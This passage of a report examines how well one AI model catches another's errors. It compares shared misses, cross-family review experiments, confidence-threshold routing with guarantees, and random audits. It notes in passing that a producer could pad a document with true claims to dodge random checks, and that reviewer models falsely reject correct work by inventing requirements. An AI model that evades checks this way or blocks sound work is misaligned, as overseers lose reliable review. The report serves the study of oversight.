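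Ambiguity cannot explain all of the correlation Kohli found. On the 179 sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.30. When the judges chose the better of two replies, where the right choice was fixed in advance, the correlation was 0.44. Kohli attributes little of the panel's shortfall to shared difficulty, but measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and a pair that people find easy may still be hard for every model.

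High agreement on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence of how often two reviewers overlook the same bug, because the form of the question also affects how often models fail together. On a four-option question, at least one of 67 models is likely to pick the right answer by luck. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without options, all the models failed on 12.7% of them. Even the requirement checks by Peng and colleagues ended in a yes or a no, whereas a reviewer reading the refund code has to notice the voucher problem before judging it.

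Two models' errors can also overlap little overall even when both accept the same wrong outputs, which are the errors that matter most. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was strict on coding tasks, often failing work for requirements that did not apply, while the other two leading models were more permissive. Suppose a strict reviewer rejects 60 correct outputs and accepts 10 wrong ones, and a permissive reviewer rejects 10 correct outputs and accepts 30 wrong ones. If the permissive reviewer accepts all 10 wrong outputs that the strict one accepts, and they reject none of the same correct outputs, their errors overlap by only 10%. Yet the permissive reviewer would catch none of the wrong outputs that the strict one missed. To judge a second check, a company needs to look at wrong outputs separately, as Gorbett and colleagues did.

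### Measuring shared misses on one's own work

A company can run this measurement itself. It collects outputs that it knows are wrong, gives each one to both reviewers separately under normal working conditions, and counts who catches what. With 500 wrong code changes, the shop might find:

| | Second reviewer catches | Second reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer catches** | 352 | 48 |
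| **First reviewer misses** | 48 | 52 |

The error correlation is 0.4, but the bottom row is more useful. It shows that the second reviewer caught 48 of the 100 errors the first had missed, which gives the 48% marginal catch rate used in the break-even rule. The precision of this estimate depends on how many errors the first reviewer missed. With 100 misses, the true rate is probably between 38% and 58%. If the shop had used only 100 wrong changes and the second reviewer had caught 10 of 20 misses, the range would be about 30% to 70%. A few hundred wrong outputs are enough for a rough estimate.

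Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes settled after 200 to 300 labelled items, but each judge was wrong on about a third of those items. If a tenth of the shop's changes are wrong, about 5,000 must be labelled to find 500 wrong ones. Peng and colleagues took around 500 hours to label 2,458 cases, so labelling 5,000 changes at that pace would take about 1,000 hours.

Planting errors in correct code is much cheaper than human labelling. It also avoids the problem that when a human label is wrong, two reviewers who are both right will appear to share an error. Suppose two reviewers give yes-or-no verdicts, each is truly wrong on 5% of items, and their errors are unrelated. If 3% of the labels are wrong, the measured correlation between their errors will be about 0.33 rather than zero. Labels based on the reviewers' own agreement instead hide shared errors. Planted errors may be easier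 to spot than real ones, so the shop should also include mistakes that customers have reported.

The shop can use the same sample to test whether a different model is worth using, by running the first reviewer again in a new session and measuring how many of its own misses it catches. If it catches 40% of them and the other model catches 48%, only 8 percentage points come from using a different model. Both reviewers should also be given a sample of correct changes, since a reviewer that flags every change would catch every planted error.

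When two reviewers have different miss rates, the correlation between their misses cannot reach 1. If one misses 10% of errors and the other 5%, the highest possible correlation is about 0.69. At that level, the weaker reviewer misses everything the better one misses. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report each correlation as a share of its maximum. In addition, they report the share of the better reviewer's errors that the other one exposes by disagreeing, which averaged about 40% in their data.

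The researchers also have a way to find some shared errors without labels. It uses pairs of statements in which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A reviewer that accepts both is wrong about one, so two reviewers that accept both share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' habit of saying yes, this test exposed 30% to 78% of the shared false acceptances in the models' own yes-or-no answers, depending on the dataset. The test gives only a minimum for shared errors, because it cannot detect a consistent misunderstanding. For example, two reviewers that both mistake the list price for the price paid will accept a €100 refund, reject the correct refund of €70, and pass the test.

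## Experiments with a different model as reviewer

The number of errors that two reviewers both miss shows how many a second reviewer could catch. Experiments with complete reviews also show how much the approved work improves and how many false alarms come with that improvement. Overall, the results favour reviewers from a different model family than the producer, but the ones that helped most were usually strong models too.

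### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, judge a pairing of producer and reviewer by its verifier gain:

verifier gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (share of all the producer's answers that are right)

Suppose a producer is right 60% of the time and a reviewer accepts 90% of its right answers. If the reviewer also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, it accepts 54 right and 12 wrong answers out of every 100. About 82% of the accepted answers are then right, a gain of 22 points over the producer's 60%. If the reviewer instead accepts 60% of the wrong answers, it lets 24 through and the gain drops to 9 points.

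The measure assumes that the producer keeps trying until the reviewer accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues ran this procedure with 144 pairings and up to ten attempts per problem. Pairings with a higher calculated gain tended to improve more.

Verifier gain doesn't account for the number of attempts needed to get an accepted answer. A reviewer that accepts only 9% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones has the same 22-point gain as the first reviewer above, but the producer needs about 15 attempts per accepted answer instead of 1.5. New attempts also help only if the producer sometimes gets the problem right. If the refund agent always reads "price" as the price paid, a reviewer that rejects its code without explanation will keep getting the same code back. The gain then measures only the quality of the accepted work, after the owner has discarded the rest.

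### Gains within and across model families

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, so all were far weaker than today's leading models. Sixteen were base models (12 Qwen and 4 Llama), which have learned to continue text but have had little training in answering questions. The main comparisons use the other 21, which had that training.

The models solved problems from nine benchmarks. Three were synthetic: Sudoku, matrix multiplication, and 3SAT, a logic puzzle about making a set of conditions true at the same time. Two were mathematics tests, and the other four covered common sense, science and social science. Each model then judged its own solutions and those of other models, from both its own family and other families, writing out its reasoning before each verdict.

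Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from checking themselves. They accepted more of the wrong answers produced by themselves or other models in their family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

For 12 of the models, the researchers also measured how similar two models' written solutions were. Reviewers accepted more of the producer's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar. Verifier gain fell clearly as similarity rose between models from different families, but the gains within families were too small to show much of a trend.

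In this study, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 count as separate families, although they come from the same developer. A base model and its further-trained version also count as separate families. The study's DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained. Some "cross-family" reviewers were therefore closely related to the producer, which probably makes the benefit of an unrelated reviewer look smaller than it is.

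Reasoning training made the Qwen models better at checking other families' work and worse at checking their own. Lu and colleagues suspect this is because trained models already check themselves while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama3's and Qwen2.5's.

Verifier gain from self-checking declines partly because training leaves fewer errors to remove. If a reviewer always accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and training raises the producer's accuracy from 40% to 75%, verifier gain falls from 27 points to 15. Improving a model's answers reduces its gain from checking itself in this way, but doesn't change the errors that other model families make. The smaller number of errors can't explain why the trained models also accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, although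 their remaining errors were probably harder to spot.

The gains were largest in mathematics, Sudoku and 3SAT, where checking an answer is easier than finding one, and smaller for matrix products and factual questions. A second model is therefore more likely to help the shop check a discount calculation than a claim about consumer law.

### Two fresh sessions or one outside model

In October 2026, Song published an experiment with longer pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. The same model then planted five errors in each, 150 in all, including wrong facts, contradictions and missing functions. The reviewers were Claude itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song had every piece reviewed three times under each of ten conditions, for a total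 of 900 sessions.

Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors a reviewer finds with the share of its findings that match a planted error. A perfect review scores 100%.

| Reviewer | All work | Code | Tutorials | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, fresh context, without the request | 28.6% | 40.7% | 24.5% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.4, without the request | 32.1% | 29.8% | 40.7% | 25.8% |
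| GPT-5.4, with the request | 32.3% | 37.2% | 42.1% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the request | 29.0% | 23.4% | 38.1% | 25.6% |

GPT-5.4's overall lead over the fresh Claude session is small enough to be due to chance. On tutorials, all six cross-model conditions scored higher than all four conditions in which Claude reviewed its own work. On code, the fresh Claude session scored higher, mainly because a larger share of its findings matched a planted error (46.9%, against 35.6% for GPT-5.4 with the request). GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the errors in code, 40.0% against 36.7%, so an owner who worries more about overpaying customers than about false alarms could prefer GPT-5.4 for the refund code. Song did not test whether these differences between types of work were larger than chance would produce.

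The lightweight reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found fewer of the planted errors than Claude did when reviewing its own work. Given the request, Gemini found 20.0%, while Claude found 27.1% in a fresh session and 28.3% in the conversation that had produced the work.

GPT-5.4 caught more of the errors that a Claude session missed than a second Claude session did. The first fresh Claude session missed 94 of the 150 errors. A second fresh session caught 8 of those (9%), bringing the total found to 64 (42.7%). GPT-5.4 caught 29 of the 94 (31%), which brought the total for Claude and GPT-5.4 to 85 (56.7%). Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to that pair as a third reviewer raised the total only to 58.0%.

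On the 29 pieces where no session failed, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives good reason to add GPT-5.4 as a reviewer but little reason to keep Claude as the other one.

The exact figures call for caution because Song worked alone, and the same model planted the errors, acted as the producer and was one of the reviewers. The Claude sessions also have no raw records. Song threw out one whole run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created its files. Fourteen outside reviews failed and are not counted.

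A program matched findings to planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand. It could credit a finding for pointing to the right line even if the finding described a different problem. It also counted a finding as a false alarm if it identified a real error that nobody had planted. The program compared keywords with Korean descriptions, although 20 of the 30 reviews in the main fresh Claude run were in English. This may have reduced Claude's matches and made the outside reviewer look better than it was.

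Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review code for computer chips. On the same 42 designs, they missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. Most reviews missed more than half of Song's planted errors, so those errors were not easy, but reviewers may rank differently on real ones. When Song repeated the comparison of pairs on older public data with natural errors, the mixed pair found only 0.5 percentage points more of the errors than two reviews by the same model, a difference that could again be chance.

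### Separating difference from ability

A reviewer from another developer is nearly always better or worse than the producer, not just different. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 was both an outsider and the reviewer that found the most. Song's results give some evidence of whether its ability or its being an outsider mattered more.

Song's three fresh Claude runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64 by itself. The pair that reached 42.7% combined the best Claude run with one of the weaker ones. GPT-5.4's misses had a correlation of about 0.31 with those of the best Claude run. If GPT-5.4 had found only as many errors as the weaker Claude run, with the same correlation, the formula for joint misses puts its pair at between 43% and 46%. On this estimate, GPT-5.4's tendency to miss different errors explains only about 1 to 4 of the 14 points between the two pairs, and the rest comes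 from it finding more errors.

Lu and colleagues' results have the same problem. When a strong model checks other families, the producers are mostly weaker than it is, but when it checks itself, the producer is equally strong. Differences in strength also affect measures of similarity, because a strong model's solutions probably differ from a weak model's partly by being right. Studies of self-preference are confounded in the same way. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a finding that strong models' preference for their own answers is mostly warranted on checkable tasks, because those answers are right.

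Song calls for a factorial experiment that varies the producer, the reviewer and the context separately. For example, four developers could each supply a strong and a weak model. All eight models would do the same tasks and then review every model's output, including their own, under the same instructions, giving 64 producer-reviewer pairings. The outputs should contain mistakes the models made naturally, along with plenty of correct work.

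The researchers could then adjust for each model's general strengths, as Jin and colleagues did with their medical answers. If reviewers still miss more errors in their own work or in that of sibling models, using a different model has a benefit beyond any difference in general ability. To measure the effect of context, the researchers would have each reviewer work once with the producer's conversation and once without it. Song never showed that conversation to an outside model, so we can't tell from the experiment whether such a model would be misled by the same assumptions.

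Jin and colleagues used only small models. A grid with two leading models comes from Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and each then reviewed both sets. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a final program, either the original or a corrected version. Hidden tests decided which programs were right:

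| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83 | 104 | 98 |

Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's failing programs and broke 5 working ones, while GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Claude's and broke 13. Xiang and colleagues conclude that Claude should review GPT-5.5's code but not the other way round. They note that their design cannot fully separate the effect of which model reviews which from the effect of the gap in the models' starting accuracy.

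The totals allow a rough estimate of the effect of using a different model as reviewer. The two cross-model pairings produced 200 correct programs out of 232, and the two self-checks produced 204. Each model counts once as writer and once as reviewer in both totals, so their general strengths cancel out. The remaining difference slightly favors self-checking but is well within chance. The choice of reviewer mattered much more, since programs that Claude reviewed passed 210 times and those that GPT-5.5 reviewed passed 194 times. The choice of writer made no difference after review, because each writer's programs passed 202 times.

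This experiment tested one pair of models on short programming puzzles, so it does not show that using a different model as reviewer is worthless. Success also depended on skill at writing programs, not only on finding errors. In one case GPT-5.5 replaced a working method with a new one that failed, which it could not have done if it had only been allowed to flag problems. Still, a team choosing between a strong model from the producer's developer and a clearly weaker model from another developer should probably choose the strong one, unless it has measured how often the producer and each reviewer miss the same errors in the team's own code.

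### False alarms from what the reviewer doesn't know

An outside reviewer can flag correct work as wrong because of gaps in its own knowledge. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from outside reviewers (9.4%) to such gaps. In 136 of those 187 cases, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool connected with the model that produced the work did not exist. Song sorted the cases by keyword without checking them by hand, so the share is approximate.

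Models have the same trouble with references to recent research. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) asked 12 models whether citations were genuine. The models wrongly flagged 5% to 70% of the real ones, and most were too likely to flag papers published after their training data ended. Reminding the models of that cutoff reduced the false alarms, but mostly because they then declined to give a verdict.

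When GPT-5.1 could look up each citation in databases, it caught 97% of the false ones, up from 84%, but it also flagged 48% of the real ones, up from 41%. It tended to flag a citation after a single search found nothing. Similarly, if the refund agent used a new feature of the shop's payment software, an older reviewer model might conclude that the agent had made the feature up. Giving the reviewer the current documentation should help, as long as it doesn't treat a missing page as proof that the feature doesn't exist.

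### Stricter reviewers and better ones

Reviewers also reject correct work even when they have all the information they need. In Mahmud's test on chip code, 11 of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but their false alarm rates ranged from 2% to 59%. Some misapplied the programming language's rules, while others invented requirements or objected to constructs the language allows.

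GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 5.5 (without extended thinking) both missed 3.5% of the faulty designs, but GPT-5.4 rejected 28.9% of the correct designs, while Claude Haiku rejected 1.8%. If 100 of 1,000 designs were faulty, GPT-5.4 would raise about 260 false alarms and Claude Haiku about 16. If each false alarm took up $15 of someone's time, the total cost would be about $3,900 for GPT-5.4 and $240 for Claude Haiku.

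Mahmud found that a majority vote by three models from different providers was right 97.4% of the time, the same as the best single model. For weaker reviewers, changing the form of the answer helped more. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86% when it had to work through the code before giving a verdict. Asking for the same reasoning after the verdict did not help, because models rarely changed a verdict they had already given.

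Asking a reviewer for more than a verdict can also make it stricter. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, reported that models rejected far more correct programs when they had to explain each rejection and propose a fix. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models and found a much smaller effect. Some of the programs labeled correct in the original study had real defects. With corrected labels, false alarms rose from 3.7% to 5.9% when the models had to explain and fix, and missed errors barely changed (1.0% and 0.8%).

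For every 100 programs, 10 of them faulty, the longer review adds about two false alarms and supplies about nine fixes that pass the tests. That seems a reasonable trade-off on short programs like these, and it is much better than the original study had suggested.

Model reviewers can also lean towards acceptance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a test on mathematics problems in which a model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. So a company can't assume that a new reviewer will err towards rejection, the safer mistake, even if the last one did.

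A simple way to tell a better reviewer from a stricter one is to subtract the share of right outputs it rejects from the share of wrong outputs it rejects. A reviewer that rejects everything scores zero. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (August 2026) used this score to test six models that reviewed planned actions, such as refunds. When one review covered more actions, the models rejected more faulty plans but also more sound ones. All six scored highest when they reviewed one or two actions at a time. For the shop, this favours several small reviews over one review of a long plan.

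The same score changes how to interpret an experiment in Tanveer's (2026) *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Three models then reviewed its answers, and Gemini revised each rejected answer once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Right after revision |
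|---|---|---|---|
| The producer itself | 85% | 35% | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 56% | 2% | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 4% | 0% | 52 |

Subtracting one column from the other gives about 51 points for the self-check and 54 for the OpenAI model, so the two told right answers from wrong ones about equally well. Tanveer, however, concludes that the OpenAI model was much better at choosing which answers to reject. The main difference was that the self-check rejected more answers. Some of that difference was accidental, because 16% of the OpenAI model's reviews came back empty or unreadable and counted as acceptances. The weak Llama model changed no final answers, although using it doubled the number of tokens.

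Which reviewer is more useful depends on what happens after a rejection. With one revision, review by the OpenAI model led to six more right answers than self-checking, though a gap that small could be chance. The self-check wrongly rejected 18 right answers, of which the producer kept 15 and changed three to wrong ones. A producer that changed its answer more often after a rejection would have lost many more right answers.

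If the owner discards rejected answers, the order reverses and the self-check does better. It accepted 34 right answers and 7 wrong ones, so 83% of what it accepted was right. The OpenAI model accepted 51 right and 21 wrong, or 71%. Their verifier gains are 31 and 19 points, so in this case a self-check beat an outside reviewer on Lu and colleagues' measure. In doing so, it rejected 18 right answers, which is acceptable if another attempt costs a few cents but not if each answer took a week.

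## Choosing which outputs get a second check

A team that cannot have a second reviewer check every change can reserve that review for the changes most likely to be wrong. Engineers call this routing. For each output, a system decides whether to release it, check it again or send it to a person.

### Releasing outputs above a threshold

The simplest kind of routing uses a confidence score, a number meant to rise with the chance that an output is right. The shop releases every change that scores above a threshold and sends the rest to a second reviewer. A higher threshold lets fewer errors through but leaves more changes to check. Two figures describe this trade-off: the share of outputs released, and the error rate among those released. Suppose 100 of 1,000 code changes are wrong, and the scores sort them like this:

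| Release if the score is at least | Share released | Wrong changes released | Error rate among released | Error rate among the changes this step adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40% | 4 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 60% | 12 | 2% | 4% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 32 | 4% | 10% |
| 0 (release everything) | 100% | 100 | 10% | 34% |

The last column matters most for setting the threshold. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 releases 200 more changes, and one in ten of them is wrong, even though the error rate among all released changes rises only from 2% to 4%. If a $2 check catches 80% of errors and raises no false alarms, then by the break-even rule, checking those 200 changes saves money when an error costs more than $25. Checking the 400 changes that score at least 0.95 saves money only when an error costs more than $250.

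The right threshold therefore depends on how serious an error would be, and one system can use several. *BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026) describes AI agents that collect facts about battery experiments from web pages and papers. The system has a strict threshold for a battery's chemistry and capacity, which a person almost always reviews, and a looser one for minor descriptive details.

A threshold is useful only if the score separates right outputs from wrong ones. If the scores were unrelated to errors, every row of the table would show an error rate of 10%, and the threshold would only set how much work goes unchecked.

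### When the score comes from the producer

The easiest way to get a score is from the agent that produced the output. The shop can ask the agent to rate its confidence, or look at the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. The refund agent would probably have given its code a high score, because its mistake about "price" would not have lowered its confidence.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of model error. When a model is uncertain, it often spreads its probability over several options, and this shows in its own score. But a model can also be confidently wrong, putting nearly all its probability on the wrong answer, and then its score looks the same as when it is right.

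They propose taking the score from a second model. It reads the question and the producer's answer, and the score is based on the probability it gives to each token of that answer:

surprise = exp(−average log probability of the answer's tokens)

The surprise is 2 if the second model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 100 if it gives every token a probability of 0.01. The check takes little compute because the second model doesn't have to generate any text.

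Gorbett and Jana measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect measure would score 1. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the producer's own uncertainty averaged 0.59 and the second model's surprise averaged 0.73. For answers from OLMo-7B, that model's own uncertainty did no better than guessing, while Qwen-7B's surprise reached 0.90.

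The producer's score is sometimes the better one. On trivia questions, Llama-3-8B's own uncertainty reached 0.86 and Qwen-7B's surprise only 0.77, perhaps because more of the errors came from ignorance than from misconceptions. All the models in this study were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Still, the producer's score is weakest for the kind of error that misled the refund agent.

### A threshold with a guarantee

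Even when a score is useful, 0.9 may not mean that 90% of such outputs are right, so someone has to compare scores with known answers to choose a threshold. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this for models that judge which of two texts people would prefer.

The method uses about 500 comparisons that people have already judged. It starts at the strictest threshold and counts how often the model's verdicts above it differ from the human ones. A small sample may contain few errors by luck, so the method also calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. At 90% confidence, this upper limit is about 9.1% for 5 wrong verdicts out of 100 and about 6.5% for 25 out of 500. The method lowers the threshold step by step while the limit stays within the target, and keeps the last threshold that passes.

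This guarantees, with at least 90% probability, that the released verdicts agree with the majority of people at least as often as the user asked. The guarantee assumes that the labelled comparisons and the later ones are independent draws from the same source. It holds even when the scores are poor, but the system then releases fewer verdicts.

Jung and colleagues found that the models' stated confidence was a very poor score. On one test, GPT-4's reached only 0.55 on a scale where a coin toss gets 0.5. They replaced it with a method they call simulated annotators, in which the model sees a few of one person's past choices and predicts that person's next choice, then repeats this with examples from other people. The score is high when the predictions agree. This method reached 0.72 on the same test.

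To save money, they put three models in a row. Mistral-7B judges first, GPT-3.5 takes the comparisons that Mistral-7B is unsure about, and GPT-4 takes what is left. Each model has its own threshold, and a comparison that falls below all three gets no verdict. The table shows results on real chatbot conversations, with a target of 85% agreement and 1,000 random splits of the data:

| Rule | Share of comparisons judged | Runs that met the target |
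|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 judges when its confidence is at least 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold set from the measured error rate with no margin for luck | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Jung and colleagues' three models | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Taking GPT-4's confidence at face value failed almost every time. Using labelled examples without allowing for chance failed nearly half the time, although it released about as many verdicts as the full method.

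The savings are less certain. GPT-4 was needed for only 17.5% of the judged comparisons, but simulating five annotators per verdict made the whole procedure cost 2.8 times as much as running GPT-4 once on every comparison. With one simulated annotator, the cost fell to about two thirds of GPT-4's, and the share of comparisons judged fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

People also disagreed more about the comparisons that got no verdict. On average, 82% chose the majority answer on those, compared with 90% on the others. Sending such cases to a stronger model may not settle them, because some are matters of taste.

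### What the labels cost

In many systems, a producer writes an answer, a reviewer model scores it and gives feedback, and the producer revises until the score is high enough or it reaches the maximum number of rounds. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) use expert labels to choose both the score threshold and the maximum number of rounds.

The method first runs the system on pilot tasks, each with a candidate threshold assigned at random. An expert marks the first answer that reaches the threshold. With three thresholds and up to ten rounds, there are 30 possible release rules. An unsafe rule could easily look safe by luck, so the method limits the chance of approving even one unsafe rule to 10%. It then picks the approved rule that releases the most answers. If it approves none, every task goes to a person.

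With at least 90% probability, no more than a chosen share of released answers, such as 5%, will be wrong. This holds even if the reviewer's scores are uninformative. But the pilot tasks must be independent draws from the same source as later work, and the producer, the reviewer and their settings must stay the same.

Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers, and a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, reviewed them. The test used an answer key with corrections in place of experts. 54% of answers were right after one round and 89% after ten, so releasing every answer would have exceeded the 5% limit.

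| Release rule | Labelled answers used | Share released | Error rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Sun's method | 1,000 | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Cho and Sun's method | 3,000 | 17.5% | 1.2% |
| Cho and Sun's method | 5,000 | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| Three scores in a row of at least 0.95 | None | 82.1% | 7.4% |
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.95 | None | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| Three perfect scores in a row | None | 1.3% | 0% |

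Waiting for several high scores in a row was not a substitute for the labels. The reviewer can give the same wrong answer a high score five times for the same reason that a repeated self-check keeps missing the same error.

The figures that rise from 2.5% to 24.2% are averages over 30 runs, and each run either approved a rule or released nothing. With 1,000 labels, 27 runs approved no rule. With 5,000, 29 runs approved the same rule, which releases the first answer to get a perfect score within ten rounds. That rule always released a quarter of the test questions, so more labels raised the average only by making its approval more likely.

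Labelling 5,000 answers is a lot of effort to hand over a quarter of the work. If labelling an answer takes as long as doing the task, the system has to handle another 20,000 tasks before it has saved as much expert time as the labelling took.

Many of those labels are needed because the company is comparing 30 rules. Answers reach the looser thresholds far more often, so at most about an eighth of the labels can have gone to answers with perfect scores. A company that chose the perfect-score rule before seeing any of the labels used to test it could approve the rule after 77 released answers with at most one error, which would take about 310 tasks. With a true error rate of 1.2%, the rule would pass this test about three times in four. If the company chose badly, it would have to start again with new labels.

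Cho and Sun show that the number of labels needed also grows with the inverse square of the margin between the true error rate and the limit, so halving the margin takes about four times as many labels. In their simulations, 600 labels were enough with a margin of five percentage points, but a margin of one point took 16,300. On 1,676 harder questions, the perfect-score rule had an error rate of 1.5% in the calibration data, yet 800 labels were never enough to approve it at a 5% limit. At a 10% limit, they were enough in 22 of 30 runs. The method therefore suits work where a few percent of errors is tolerable, but it needs a very large number of labels where almost no errors are.

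### When the guarantee lapses

Both guarantees depend on the labelled examples being similar to future work. Suppose an AI system decides refunds, and it gets 1% of ordinary orders wrong but half of orders with vouchers. If 2% of orders use a voucher, its overall error rate is about 2%. If a promotion raises that share to 20%, the error rate rises to 10.8%. The system's confidence may not change, so the refunds would still pass the threshold and be released.

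A guarantee about the average error rate can also hold even if the system does badly on one group of cases. If vouchers make up 5% of released refunds, the system can get every voucher wrong and still meet a 5% error limit, provided the other refunds are all correct. Setting a separate threshold for each group avoids this, but each group then needs its own labels.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an error limit still holds when the work changes. The researchers set thresholds for small language models to keep errors within 10%, then gave the models new subjects, different mixes of cases and altered lists of options. Errors exceeded the limit in 5 to 15 of 27 tests with a simple confidence score, and in 3 to 5 with a score that combined several warning signs. A working guarantee would have allowed about 3. The combined score helped a lot, but the researchers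 note that no guarantee is possible for changes nobody has seen.

Milder changes may do no harm. When Jung and colleagues set thresholds using texts from some chatbots and then judged texts from others, more than 90% of runs still met the target.

Some changes are also easy to detect. Saeed and colleagues compared the mix of the model's recent answers with the usual mix and detected 95% to 99% of the changes in case mix that confidence-based monitors had missed. A shop could similarly watch for a sudden rise in full-price refunds.

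The scores change meaning when the producer or the reviewer is replaced with a new version, and they can also change when a prompt does. The company then needs new labels. For example, a company might label 5,000 outputs to set a rule that releases a quarter of its work without a second check. If the developer replaces the model after 10,000 tasks, the rule has saved only 2,500 checks, half the effort that went into labeling.

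### Disagreement between models as a trigger

Another way to route outputs, which needs no threshold, is to have two reviewers look at each one and send a person only the ones they disagree on. This catches an error whenever exactly one reviewer notices it.

In the shop's earlier measurement, two reviewers disagreed on 96 of 500 wrong changes and both passed 52. Suppose they also reviewed 4,500 correct changes, and each independently flagged 10% of them as wrong. They would disagree on 810 of those. The person would read all 906 disagreements and find an error in about one in nine. The 52 wrong changes that both reviewers passed would go out with the same two approvals as 3,645 correct ones, so the verdicts couldn't be used to tell them apart.

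Using more models reduces these errors but, as the earlier panels showed, doesn't eliminate them. On one chemistry question in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families all named the right compound but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure.

Adding a confidence threshold to the agreement rule may not help much with such errors. In Ding's small exploratory comparison, GPT and Claude models were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared, with average confidence scores of about 0.85 and 0.78 out of 1.

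Studying the two models' agreement more closely doesn't seem to help either. Gorbett and colleagues tried to pick out the shared errors among claims that both models had accepted. A classifier that used one model's internal activity did as well as one that used both models' activity, and a standard method for reading a single model did better still. A more accurate reviewer was more useful than more information about how the two models agreed.

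Disagreement is therefore a good reason to look at an output again, but agreement is a weak reason to stop checking.

### Random audits

The shop has plenty of evidence about the outputs it sends for a second check, but almost none about those it releases without one. If the person checking finds fewer errors, the producer may have improved, or more of its errors may be scoring above the threshold and being released without a check.

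A random audit can tell the two apart. The shop picks changes at random from all those released, including the ones with the highest scores, and checks them thoroughly. The check should be external, such as a comparison with the bank's records. The share found to be wrong is an estimate of the error rate among all released changes.

An audit needs a fair number of cases. If 2% of released changes are wrong, a random sample of 100 has about a 13% chance of containing no errors. After a clean audit of 100 changes, the true error rate could be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), and after a clean audit of 300, as high as 1%. The audited cases can also serve as new labels for setting the threshold. Random selection also makes concealment harder, because a contractor cannot know which changes will be audited.

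Random checks are much worse at clearing a single long document. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, consider a document with n claims, f of them false, where a reviewer checks b claims at random. The chance of missing every false claim is the number of ways to pick b claims from the true ones, divided by the number of ways to pick b from all of them:

chance of missing every error = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

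If 2 of a report's 100 claims are wrong, a reviewer that checks 20 claims at random has only about a 36% chance of finding an error (1 − (80 × 79)/(100 × 99)). It would have to check 69 claims for a 90% chance. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every false claim it checks. If it overlooks a fifth of them, checking 20 claims finds an error only about 30% of the time.

A clean result is therefore weak evidence that the report has no errors. If half of all such reports have no errors and the other half have two each, a report that passes 20 checks has a 61% chance of being error-free, up from 50% before the checks.

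A fixed number of checks is less likely to catch an error in a longer document. Bańka and Chudziak found that a document with 2 errors passed 5 checks 22% of the time when it contained 10 claims and 88% of the time when it contained 80. A producer can therefore make its errors harder to find by adding true statements. The number of checks has to grow roughly in line with the document's length for a pass to stay equally convincing. A reviewer has to check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80, to be 80% confident that a document that passes has no errors.

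Bańka and Chudziak built their documents from separate benchmark claims and treated every error as equally serious. In a real report, a reviewer can do better than picking claims at random by starting with those that matter most or look least certain. But checks aimed at suspicious claims don't give a fair estimate of the overall error rate, so some checks still have to be random.

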